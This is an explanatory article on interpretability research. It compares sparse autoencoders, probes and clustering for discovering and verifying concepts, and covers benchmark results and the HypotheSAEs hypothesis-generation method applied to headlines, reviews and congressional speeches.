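# Unsupervised discovery and supervised verification of concepts in interpretability research

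## What are discovery and confirmation in interpretability, and why separate them?

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain neural networks, and the data they learn from, in terms people can understand. Much of it studies concepts, which are properties that an input may or may not have and that a person can state in words, such as "mentions being surprised" or "refers to Italy". Researchers can pick a concept in advance and look for it, or they can run an unsupervised method, which works without labels, and see which concepts it finds. Some studies do both in sequence. They first use an unsupervised method to propose candidate concepts, which is the discovery step, and then test each candidate against labels, new data or an experiment on the model, which is the confirmation step.

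### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. An embedding is a similar list that represents a whole text, such as a headline, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Both contain a lot of information about a text, but the numbers have no labels to explain what they mean. The standard view is that a single number in the list (a neuron) is involved in many unrelated concepts, so a researcher learns almost nothing by examining the numbers one at a time.

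When the concept is known beforehand, researchers can avoid this problem by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a labelled property from activations. To look for "refers to Italy", they collect texts that do and don't refer to Italy, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. An even simpler detector, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the texts without the concept from the average of the texts with it, and scores new texts along the resulting direction. Researchers should test either detector on held-out data, which for a probe means examples outside its training set. In a discovery workflow, it means data that played no part in proposing, selecting or describing the candidates.

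A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations, the input or the training data and observing how the output changes. The two usual interventions on activations are steering, which adds a concept's direction, and ablation, which removes its contribution.

### Clustering and sparse autoencoders

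Clustering is the simplest way to look for concepts without labels. It sorts texts or activations into groups of near neighbours, and each group becomes a candidate concept. It usually puts each text in exactly one group, even though a headline about a climate protest in Mexico belongs with texts about climate, protests and Mexico.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several at once. It is a small neural network that takes an activation or embedding $x$ of $D$ numbers, converts it into a vector $z$ of $M$ numbers, usually many more than $D$, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. Each of the $M$ units is a latent; papers also call it a feature, a neuron or a code. Only a few latents may be active for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the common "TopK" form as follows:

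$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder, in the top line, shifts $x$ by a learned offset, multiplies it by a learned matrix with one row per latent, and adds another offset. TopK keeps the $K$ largest of the $M$ results and sets the rest to zero, with $K$ far smaller than $M$, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The decoder, in the middle line, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$, each of which is the direction of one latent. Training minimizes the loss, which is the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Another version drops TopK and adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, where a larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero.

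Researchers can also use these equations to steer a model with an SAE. They change one entry of $z$ to get $z'$ and pass $x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the rest of the model. Editing $x$ this way, rather than replacing it with the decoder's output, prevents the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting the experiment.

SAE training often produces latents that people can name. A dataset covers a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence contains only a handful. Suppose an SAE may use eight latents per headline. If one latent mixed protests with cats, activating it for a protest headline would push the rebuilt vector towards cats, and another latent would have to cancel that error, using up one of the eight. Training therefore tends towards latents that each stand for something that recurs as a unit, and people often have words for such units.

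That is an unproven intuition. It rests on an assumption stated in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), that every data point is a sparse linear combination of underlying concepts. In a discussion of *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda* (2024), its author admitted to having no formal justification for expecting sparsity to produce short descriptions, beyond a vague assumption about the data and the fact that it appears to work. The loss has no term for meaning, and the latents it produces are often entangled, so that one latent responds to several distinct concepts or many latents share a single one. Researchers still disagree about how far latents are real units of a model.

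### How a latent gets its description

A trained SAE produces numbered latents without names, usually far too many for anyone to read through, so researchers use a language model to name them. In the basic procedure, they show the model texts on which a latent is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active or inactive, and ask what the strongly active texts have in common. The answer is the latent's description. To score it, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the described concept, and researchers measure the description's fidelity, which is how well these marks agree with the latent's actual activations.

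The results can be specific. Peng and colleagues list descriptions such as "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Economic inequality" for an SAE trained on news headlines. An SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress has one latent for criticism of congressional inaction and another for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### What goes wrong with either approach alone

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. The probe will also use anything that separates the labels, even something unrelated to the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One sparse autoencoder latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the latent was active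 mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels to detect AI writing also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Unsupervised methods have the opposite problem of producing too many candidates. The SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models have up to about a million latents each. When researchers compare a million candidates with any outcome, many will match it by chance, so serious workflows correct for the number of tests. Descriptions written by language models make the problem worse, because a language model can find a common theme in almost any handful of texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

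Even an accurate description may hold only for a narrow range of inputs. Another of their latents was described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The latent had captured the English phrase rather than the language-independent idea that the description suggests.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats every description as a hypothesis. It counts a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. The evidence is moderate when the description predicts activation on unseen texts, both positive and negative. It is stronger when the description predicts correctly on hard negatives (texts that look as if they should activate the latent but shouldn't)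 and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

Discovery and confirmation are separate steps because the texts that suggested a description will nearly always seem to support it. Testing the description requires new data, which can contradict it. Discovery can find concepts that nobody had thought to label, which a probe can't do.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use a similar division to explain why SAEs have done badly in some large comparisons and well in others. They separate tasks that start from an already specified concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic, from tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding what predicts whether people click on a headline. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but still a very good one for discovering unknown ones.

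"Unknown" here means only that the researcher doesn't know beforehand that surprise, out of countless possible properties, is the one that predicts clicks. Surprise itself is a familiar concept.

They give two reasons why SAEs should do worse than other methods when the concept is known. First, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe trained on the original has an advantage. Second, the alternative for steering is to prompt the model to include the concept, which should work well because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

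The same weakness matters less in discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise misses a third of the surprised headlines. It is a bad detector, but it may still be an adequate source of hypotheses. Once it has suggested the concept "mentions being surprised", researchers can mark every headline for surprise directly, without the latent, and check whether the marks predict clicks. Errors in discovery are tolerable to the extent that a later test catches them, so the case for SAEs as discovery tools depends heavily on the confirmation step.

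Peng and colleagues cite as positive evidence HypotheSAEs, a method that uses SAEs to generate hypotheses about text datasets, and Anthropic's work tracing how a language model plans a rhyme or adds two numbers. This evidence is limited compared with the negative results, which come from benchmarks with hundreds of tasks.

### The benchmarks behind the negative results

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting basketball players by name and recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on the last token of every text. As baselines, they trained five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, on these activations. For the SAE probe, they ran the activations through the SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes,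 and trained a logistic regression only on those.

They then tested how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the available methods. For every task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on a separate test set. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might protect a probe from overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, unbalanced the classes and flipped up to half the labels, but SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with shifted test texts, such as the French living rooms, SAE probes often generalized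 worse than logistic regression.

An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. When SAE probes could use every token in a text but the baselines could use only the last one, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines were also given a sensible way to use all the tokens. Newer SAE designs have helped little, with *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reporting only marginal gains over older SAEs on the same 113 datasets.

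The other large benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers steering as well as detection. It uses synthetic texts generated with and without each of 500 concepts. In detection, the SAE latent whose description matched the concept had an average AUC of 0.695. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised this to 0.917. Difference-in-means, which needs only labels and subtraction, scored 0.942. Most of the SAE's shortfall against difference-in-means therefore came from choosing latents by their descriptions.

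For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAE steering 0.165.

### Two objections, and what has happened since

Peng and colleagues acknowledge two possible objections to their position. Someone could accept the distinction but argue that the important problems involve known concepts, as steering does, so SAEs deserve no extra attention. Someone could also argue that the distinction is too strong, because better methods may yet make SAEs competitive on known concepts too.

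The latter view has gained some support. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. To supply the labels, they matched latents to the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still trailed prompting. Because the experiment kept only the best matches, it shows that some latents steer well but leaves open whether an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user wants.

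Other recent evidence points the other way. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on steering which language a model answers in, where difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two pipelines edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### The argument over Google DeepMind's decision

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give SAE research a lower priority. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were not in the detectors' training data. They had hoped that a probe on a few meaningful latents would generalize better than one on raw activations, but it did worse. This result, along with those of Kantamneni, Wu and others,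 persuaded them that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. They still saw some use for the method. An SAE had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as ending in brackets, though they thought they could have found this without one, given more time.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected in the comments that the failure is little evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that generalize better. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the decision rested on accumulated failed applications and known flaws. In Nanda's view the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, since a small gap would have been fine but a large one suggests that the right concept is missing. Marks is right that the probing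 result alone can't distinguish a bad SAE from a mistaken expectation that sparse probes would generalize better, but Nanda also relied on other evidence.

Marks also pointed out that researchers sometimes know the concept but can't get data that isolates it, a case that doesn't fit neatly into known or unknown. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely partly on gender. Researchers who know about the problem but have no gender labels can look through the latents and remove the ones related to gender. Marks expected more of interpretability's value to come from cases like this than from surprises, but acknowledged that deleting gendered words had also worked well on that task.

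By the end of 2025, the two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but advises anyone with a clear target to build a dataset for it instead. Peng and colleagues take nearly the same position. The DeepMind team later published SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attributed the release to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study what happens inside models.

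Researchers still disagree about how much discovery is worth and whether SAEs are the best way to do it. One participant in the LessWrong thread compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and doubted that they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training. The punctuation case partly supports that doubt, because an ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw.

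### The workflow in four stages

Studies that combine discovery with confirmation differ a great deal in their details, but most of them go through the same four stages.

1. **Propose.** Researchers run an SAE or a clustering method over texts, embeddings or activations. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for, and it returns anything from dozens to a million candidates.
2. **Select.** They keep the few candidates that bear on their question. For headlines, these might be the latents whose activations best predict clicks; inside a model, the latents that are active while it works on a particular task. Labels or outcomes often enter here, so the selected candidates already fit the data that picked them.
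3. **Describe.** A language model, or sometimes a person, reads examples and puts each remaining candidate into words.
4. **Test.** Researchers check the stated concept on held-out data or with an intervention. A claim about texts calls for new texts, marked for the concept itself. A claim about what a model computes calls for a change to its activations, along with controls that show the edit did more than damage the model.

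## How does a text dataset become a list of tested hypotheses?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that takes texts paired with outcomes, such as headlines and their clicks, and produces a list of concepts that may predict the outcome. Researchers then test these concepts on held-out texts.

### The headline experiments

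The website Upworthy ran thousands of A/B tests on its headlines. In each test, it showed every visitor one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and counted the clicks. Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test, put each pair in random order, and set the outcome to 1 if the first headline had the higher rate and 0 otherwise. Both headlines in a pair belong to the same article, so the popularity of its subject can't explain the difference in their click rates.

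The training set had 8,800 pairs, the validation set had 1,000 and the held-out set had 4,400. Upworthy had reused some headlines in several tests, so the pairs were split so that no headline appeared in both the training and held-out sets.

Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so the experiments can measure how a whole headline affects clicks. They can't show which part of the headline was responsible, because two versions usually differ in several ways.

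### Training the autoencoder without the clicks

Movva and colleagues first use a standard OpenAI model to convert every headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They then train a TopK sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the training headlines, without using the clicks.

The total number of latents, $M$, and the number that may be active for one text, $k$, determine how fine-grained the latents are. For restaurant reviews, an SAE with 16 latents might have one for any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 might have separate latents for high and low prices. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained one SAE with 256 latents and another with 32, to get both specific and general concepts, and pooled the 288 latents. Researchers train far larger SAEs on language models, but these latents only have to cover what occurs in headlines.

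The clicks do influence the discovery step indirectly. Movva and colleagues tried several values of $M$ and $k$ and kept the ones whose latents best predicted clicks on the validation pairs. They did not use the held-out pairs at this stage.

### Selecting 20 latents

Each headline now has 288 activations, most of them zero. For each pair, Movva and colleagues subtract the second headline's activations from the first's, and use the differences to predict which headline won. They do this with a lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty. For a numerical outcome, it solves

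$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

where $y$ holds the $N$ outcomes, $Z$ has a row for each text and a column for each latent, and $\beta$ has a weight for each latent. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as which headline won, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The penalty grows with the absolute size of every weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that leaves exactly 20 latents with nonzero weights, and these are the selected candidates.

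The lasso fits all the latents together and tends to drop those that add little predictive information beyond the others. Ranking the latents by their individual correlation with the outcome would be simpler, but if three latents all responded to surprise, all three could rank near the top.

### Describing the selected latents

GPT-4o writes a description of each selected latent from ten texts on which the latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active. For the headlines, "strongly" means the top fifth of the latent's nonzero activations and "weakly" means the bottom tenth. One latent was strongly active on a headline ending "What They Found Was A Big Surprise" and weakly active on one about a cable package that might be an illusion. GPT-4o described this latent as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

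The weakly active texts are hard negatives that discourage overly broad descriptions. GPT-4o doesn't see the clicks, so it can't adjust a description to fit the outcome.

Movva and colleagues repeat the procedure three times with different sample texts to get three candidate descriptions. For each description, a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, marks whether the concept appears in each of 100 texts on which the latent is strongly active and 100 on which it is weakly active. They keep the description with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts containing the concept on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of the latent's active texts that contain the concept.

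### Testing the descriptions on held-out headlines

Next, GPT-4o-mini checks whether each held-out headline fits each of the 20 descriptions. Movva and colleagues regress the outcome on all 20 sets of answers together. They count a hypothesis as significant if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 tests (the Bonferroni correction).

The latents have no role in this test. In *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for the software, Movva, Peng and colleagues list it as a separate final step that uses only the descriptions. The outcome enters at three points:

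| Step | Data | Uses the clicks? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the autoencoders | Training headlines | No |
| Choose their size | Validation pairs | Yes |
| Select 20 latents | Training pairs | Yes |
| Write and score the descriptions | Headlines outside the held-out set | No |
| Mark the held-out headlines | Held-out headlines | No |
| Regress the outcome on the marks | Held-out pairs | Yes |

The marks contain errors. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared language models with three experts on 1,000 social media posts and ten properties, such as whether a post uses a metaphor. GPT-4o's marks had an F1 of 0.79 against the experts' majority vote. To see how much errors matter, the researchers flipped 10% of the marks at random in their own hypothesis-generation system. The number of significant headline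 hypotheses fell from 18 to 15, so random errors mostly hide real relationships.

Systematic errors could do more harm, especially since GPT-4o-mini both chooses the descriptions and labels the held-out texts. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of job advertisements, uses GPT-6 Luna to write hypotheses and GPT-6.1 Terra to judge whether an advertisement has the stated characteristic. It also separately reports the activation of a latent, the claim based on it, and the judgment about each text.

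### What an accurate description guarantees

The method selects latents but tests their descriptions, so a latent that predicts clicks well could have a description that doesn't. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power the method can lose this way.

Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The separation score is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the concept:

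$$S(\hat{Z}) = \left| E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0] \right|$$

$S(Z)$ is the same for the latent. The infidelity of the description is

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

and the result, which they call a triangle inequality, is

$$\left| S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z) \right| \le \delta$$

The description's score is therefore at least $S(Z) - \delta$.

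The proof compares the texts that contain the concept with the texts on which the latent is active. Most of these texts are in both groups. The exceptions are false alarms, where the concept is present but the latent is inactive, and misses, where the latent is active but the concept is absent. Because every outcome lies between 0 and 1, the two groups' average outcomes can differ by at most the larger of $1-\text{precision}$ and $1-\text{recall}$. The same reasoning applies to the texts without the concept and those on which the latent is inactive. If the concept is rare, these groups are much larger, so the same mismatched texts barely change their averages. Adding the two bounds gives $\delta$.

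Consider a latent that is active on 5% of texts and has a separation score of 0.20. Its description has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, which sounds good. Then

$$\delta = \frac{1-0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.16, \qquad S(\hat{Z}) \ge 0.20 - 0.16 = 0.04$$

The result guarantees only that the description keeps at least about a fifth of the latent's separation. The actual score may be much higher, since the limit assumes the worst case, in which the mismatched texts have the outcomes that lower the score most. But most effects in the headline data are smaller than 0.20. The surprise hypothesis, for example, has a separation score of 0.16. For a latent with that score and the same 5% prevalence, precision and recall would both have to exceed about 0.85 for the guarantee to be above zero.

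Researchers also can't insert the measured F1 directly into the formula, because Movva and colleagues measure it on equal numbers of strongly and weakly active texts, whereas inactive texts far outnumber active ones in the full dataset. Suppose GPT-4o-mini finds the concept in 85% of the strongly active sample and about 9% of the weakly active one, for a precision of 0.90. If it also found the concept in 9% of all other texts, then among 1,000 texts it would correctly mark about 43 of the 50 active ones and wrongly mark about 90 of the 950 others, and precision would fall to 0.32. The real fall should be smaller, because texts on which the latent is inactive are usually easier to rule out, but researchers can't tell how much smaller from the balanced sample.

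Finally, the latent's separation score is estimated on the same data used to select it, so picking the best 20 of 288 latents favours those that scored well partly by luck. The inequality gives a reason to look for predictive latents and describe them accurately, but only the held-out test can show whether a particular description predicts the outcome.

In practice, better descriptions do predict better. Movva and colleagues took 20 latents from an SAE trained on restaurant reviews and generated ten descriptions of each. The median F1 was 0.79 for each latent's best description and 0.53 for its worst. Together, the 20 best descriptions explained 76% of the variation in ratings on held-out reviews, compared with 61% for the 20 worst. For one latent, the better description was about disputes over billing or refunds, which predicted ratings. The worse one was about the restaurant's attempts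 to respond to a problem, which had no significant correlation with ratings, so the latent would have looked useless to a researcher who saw only that description.

### Recovering topics that are already known

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

- **BERTopic** sorts the embeddings into clusters. They selected the clusters that predict the outcome with a lasso and had a language model label them.
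- **NLParam**, from Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and asks a language model to label its hidden units. It keeps a label only if marking the whole dataset for it improves the predictions.
- **HypoGeniC**, from Zhou and colleagues, shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. It scores them on further examples and uses the ones they get wrong to propose new hypotheses.

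Movva and colleagues first tested the methods on data with known answers. They took the five most common categories in a set of about 12,000 Wikipedia articles, such as episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic tropical cyclones, and labelled an article 1 if it belonged to any of the five and 0 otherwise. The methods were given only this combined label and had to recover the five categories. The researchers repeated the test with 15 Wikipedia categories and with the five most common topics among about 21,000 US congressional bills.

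The evaluation matched each hypothesis to a category and used F1 to measure how well the texts it marked agreed with the category's members. With five Wikipedia categories, HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.58, BERTopic 0.48, and NLParam and HypoGeniC 0.15 each. With 15 categories, HypotheSAEs scored 0.47 and BERTopic 0.40. On the bills, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65, but BERTopic scored higher, 0.88 to 0.78, when GPT-4o rated how similar the hypotheses were in meaning to the true topics.

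HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five Wikipedia categories exactly. The other three hypotheses were related to a category but too broad or too narrow. For example, one was about New York state routes, but the category covered roads throughout the northeastern United States. All these tests concern topics, which clustering also handles well. They provide less evidence of how well the method captures tone or framing, which matter for headlines.

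### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

The main comparison used three real datasets: the Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the 109th US Congress (2005–07) with each speaker's party. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant on held-out data and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

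| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (AUC 0.69) | 15 (R² 0.76) | 15 (AUC 0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (AUC 0.66) | 11 (R² 0.58) | 8 (AUC 0.65) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (AUC 0.62) | 12 (R² 0.65) | 10 (AUC 0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (AUC 0.65) | 12 (R² 0.78) | 5 (AUC 0.68) | 20 of 60 |

In the headlines, mentions of surprise, embarrassing situations and photographs predicted more clicks. Direct questions to the reader, environmental issues and projects that help a community predicted fewer clicks. Each concept had only a small effect on its own. Mentions of photographs or images had the largest separation score, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51.

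HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", more or less restate the rating. HypotheSAEs produced hypotheses about food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which would be more informative to a restaurant owner.

The count of significant hypotheses somewhat overstates how many separate things a method has discovered. Putting all 20 hypotheses in one regression penalizes duplicates, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, hypotheses that differ only slightly in meaning can each be significant. Six of the 15 Yelp hypotheses from HypotheSAEs are about bad service or badly behaved staff. A concept can also be significant in a joint regression even if it makes little difference by itself. "Discusses economic growth or growth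 rates" counts as a significant hypothesis about party, but its separation score is 0.01.

The conditions of the comparison mostly favoured the other methods. Movva and colleagues let them use up to 50 times as much money and time as HypotheSAEs, so NLParam and HypoGeniC could train on up to 20,000 texts, which covered all the headline pairs but only part of the Yelp and Congress data. HypoGeniC's one disadvantage was that it proposed hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, its default, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o.

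An outside comparison was less favourable to HypotheSAEs on small datasets. Sengupta and colleagues tested it against HypoGeniC on five tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples each, using GPT-4o to make the final predictions. HypoGeniC was more accurate on all five, though only slightly on headlines (63.2% against 61.9%). HypotheSAEs was slightly ahead on congressional speeches, with 40,000 training examples. This fits how the methods work, because an SAE has to learn its concepts from the dataset, while a language model can already suggest many plausible ones. The comparison measured predictive accuracy rather than the number of significant hypotheses, but it suggests that researchers with only a few hundred texts should consider asking a language model for hypotheses directly.

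### How much of the result is due to the autoencoder?

HypotheSAEs differs from the other methods in several ways, so the SAE may not be the reason for its higher count. To test this, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with three alternatives in turn and left everything else unchanged. The first applied the lasso directly to the 1,536 numbers of the embedding. The second applied it after principal component analysis had compressed the embedding to 256 numbers. The third trained a neural network with 20 hidden units to predict the outcome, then described those units.

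| Source of the candidates | Significant hypotheses | Average fidelity (F1) | Average predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 45 of 60 | 0.84 | 0.717 |
| Embedding | 30 of 60 | 0.55 | 0.706 |
| Principal components | 23 of 60 | 0.55 | 0.697 |
| Hidden units | 27 of 60 | 0.64 | 0.699 |

The SAE's main benefit is that its latents are easier to describe. The latents had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the hidden units, the best result without an SAE. The SAE also produced 50% more significant hypotheses than the best alternative, but overall predictiveness hardly changed. The alternatives tended to produce generic, overlapping descriptions, which can predict an outcome quite well without explaining much about it.

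The embedding version also shows that the parts of the method other than the SAE matter. It produced 30 significant hypotheses without an SAE, more than NLParam, BERTopic or HypoGeniC.

Movva and colleagues also measured where predictive power is lost. On the headlines, most of the loss came from the SAE, whose full set of latents predicted clicks with an AUC about 0.08 lower than the original embeddings did. Larger SAEs didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them. On Yelp, the loss came mainly from converting latents into descriptions, which lowered $R^2$ by 0.06. On Congress, it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 latents, which suggests there was more to find.

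The method can't recover anything the embeddings lack. In their documentation, Movva and colleagues advise users to check first whether a simple regression on the embeddings predicts the outcome on held-out data. If the regression doesn't predict the outcome at all, the method probably won't work well.

### Human ratings and costs

Three computational social scientists who didn't write the paper rated the significant hypotheses from the headlines and Congress datasets. They judged whether each hypothesis helped them understand the outcome and whether it was clear enough to apply to new texts. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second with seven that were both, but it had only 11 significant hypotheses to rate, so its success rate was 64%, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs therefore had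 a larger advantage in the number of good hypotheses than in the percentage that were good.

The method is also fast and cheap. Generating hypotheses from the speeches in Congress took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, although both used fewer speeches. BERTopic was the fastest and cheapest of the four, at three minutes and $0.19.

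HypotheSAEs is cheaper because it selects latents before describing them. One pass through the SAE gives all of a text's activations and takes almost no compute, whereas marking a text for a described concept requires a call to a language model. Marking all 114,000 training excerpts for 4,096 concepts would take about 467 million calls. HypotheSAEs uses language models only for the 20 latents it selects. Writing one description per latent instead of choosing the best of three lowers the cost on Congress to $0.15 and reduces the number of significant hypotheses from 15 to 14.

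The confirmation step now costs more than the discovery step. According to the documentation, finding hypotheses in 20,000 Yelp reviews costs about $0.40 with the newer OpenAI models that the software uses by default. Testing 20 hypotheses on only 2,000 held-out reviews takes 40,000 marks and costs $3.50.

### Were the hypotheses new?

A hypothesis can pass the held-out test and still repeat what earlier studies found. Movva and colleagues tested for this by adding the earlier findings to the regression and seeing which of their own hypotheses remained significant.

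For headlines, the HypotheSAEs paper tested its hypotheses alongside five from a 2024 study by Batista and Ross, who also used a language model to generate ideas and then had people check them. Those five predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

For Congress, they used a well-known list by Gentzkow and colleagues of 300 two- and three-word phrases, half typical of Republicans and half of Democrats. This time they generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. The phrases alone had an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 were still significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to understand. For example, "oil companies" is on the list as a Democratic phrase, but readers can't tell from the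 phrase alone what Democrats think of oil companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats criticize oil companies or the industry's practices.

These checks show that the hypotheses contain information that the earlier findings lack, but not that nobody had thought of the hypotheses before. Other researchers had found that negative and emotionally intense words attract clicks. Several of the hypotheses about headlines, such as those about embarrassment and surprise, are more specific versions of that finding. Movva and colleagues present the added precision as the main improvement over that work.

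### A significant hypothesis with a misleading explanation

In the speeches, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. The next two, mentions of committee hearings and the scheduling of votes, were also about procedure. None of the three expresses a political view. Members ask for unanimous consent to get routine business done quickly, and the majority party manages most of that business.

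Sengupta and colleagues examined the phrase in speeches from several Congresses. About 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The phrase predicted Republican speakers in these speeches too, but not after the researchers controlled for the session. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the relationship was reversed, so the phrase indicates which party is in charge.

They criticize HypotheSAEs for accepting the hypothesis without further questions. In the original study, though, further questions about the same data wouldn't have helped much. Every speech, including the held-out ones, came from the 109th Congress, in which Republicans had the majority, so the effect of being Republican couldn't be separated from the effect of being in the majority. The test correctly confirmed that the phrase predicted party in 2005–07, but it couldn't show why. BERTopic's three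 strongest Republican hypotheses were also procedural, so the error isn't specific to SAEs.

When researchers do have data on a possible confounder, they can use it during selection. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, call HypotheSAEs the state of the art but show that its lasso can miss two kinds of difference. One occurs only in a small group of texts, so larger groups obscure it. The other goes in opposite directions in different groups and cancels out overall.

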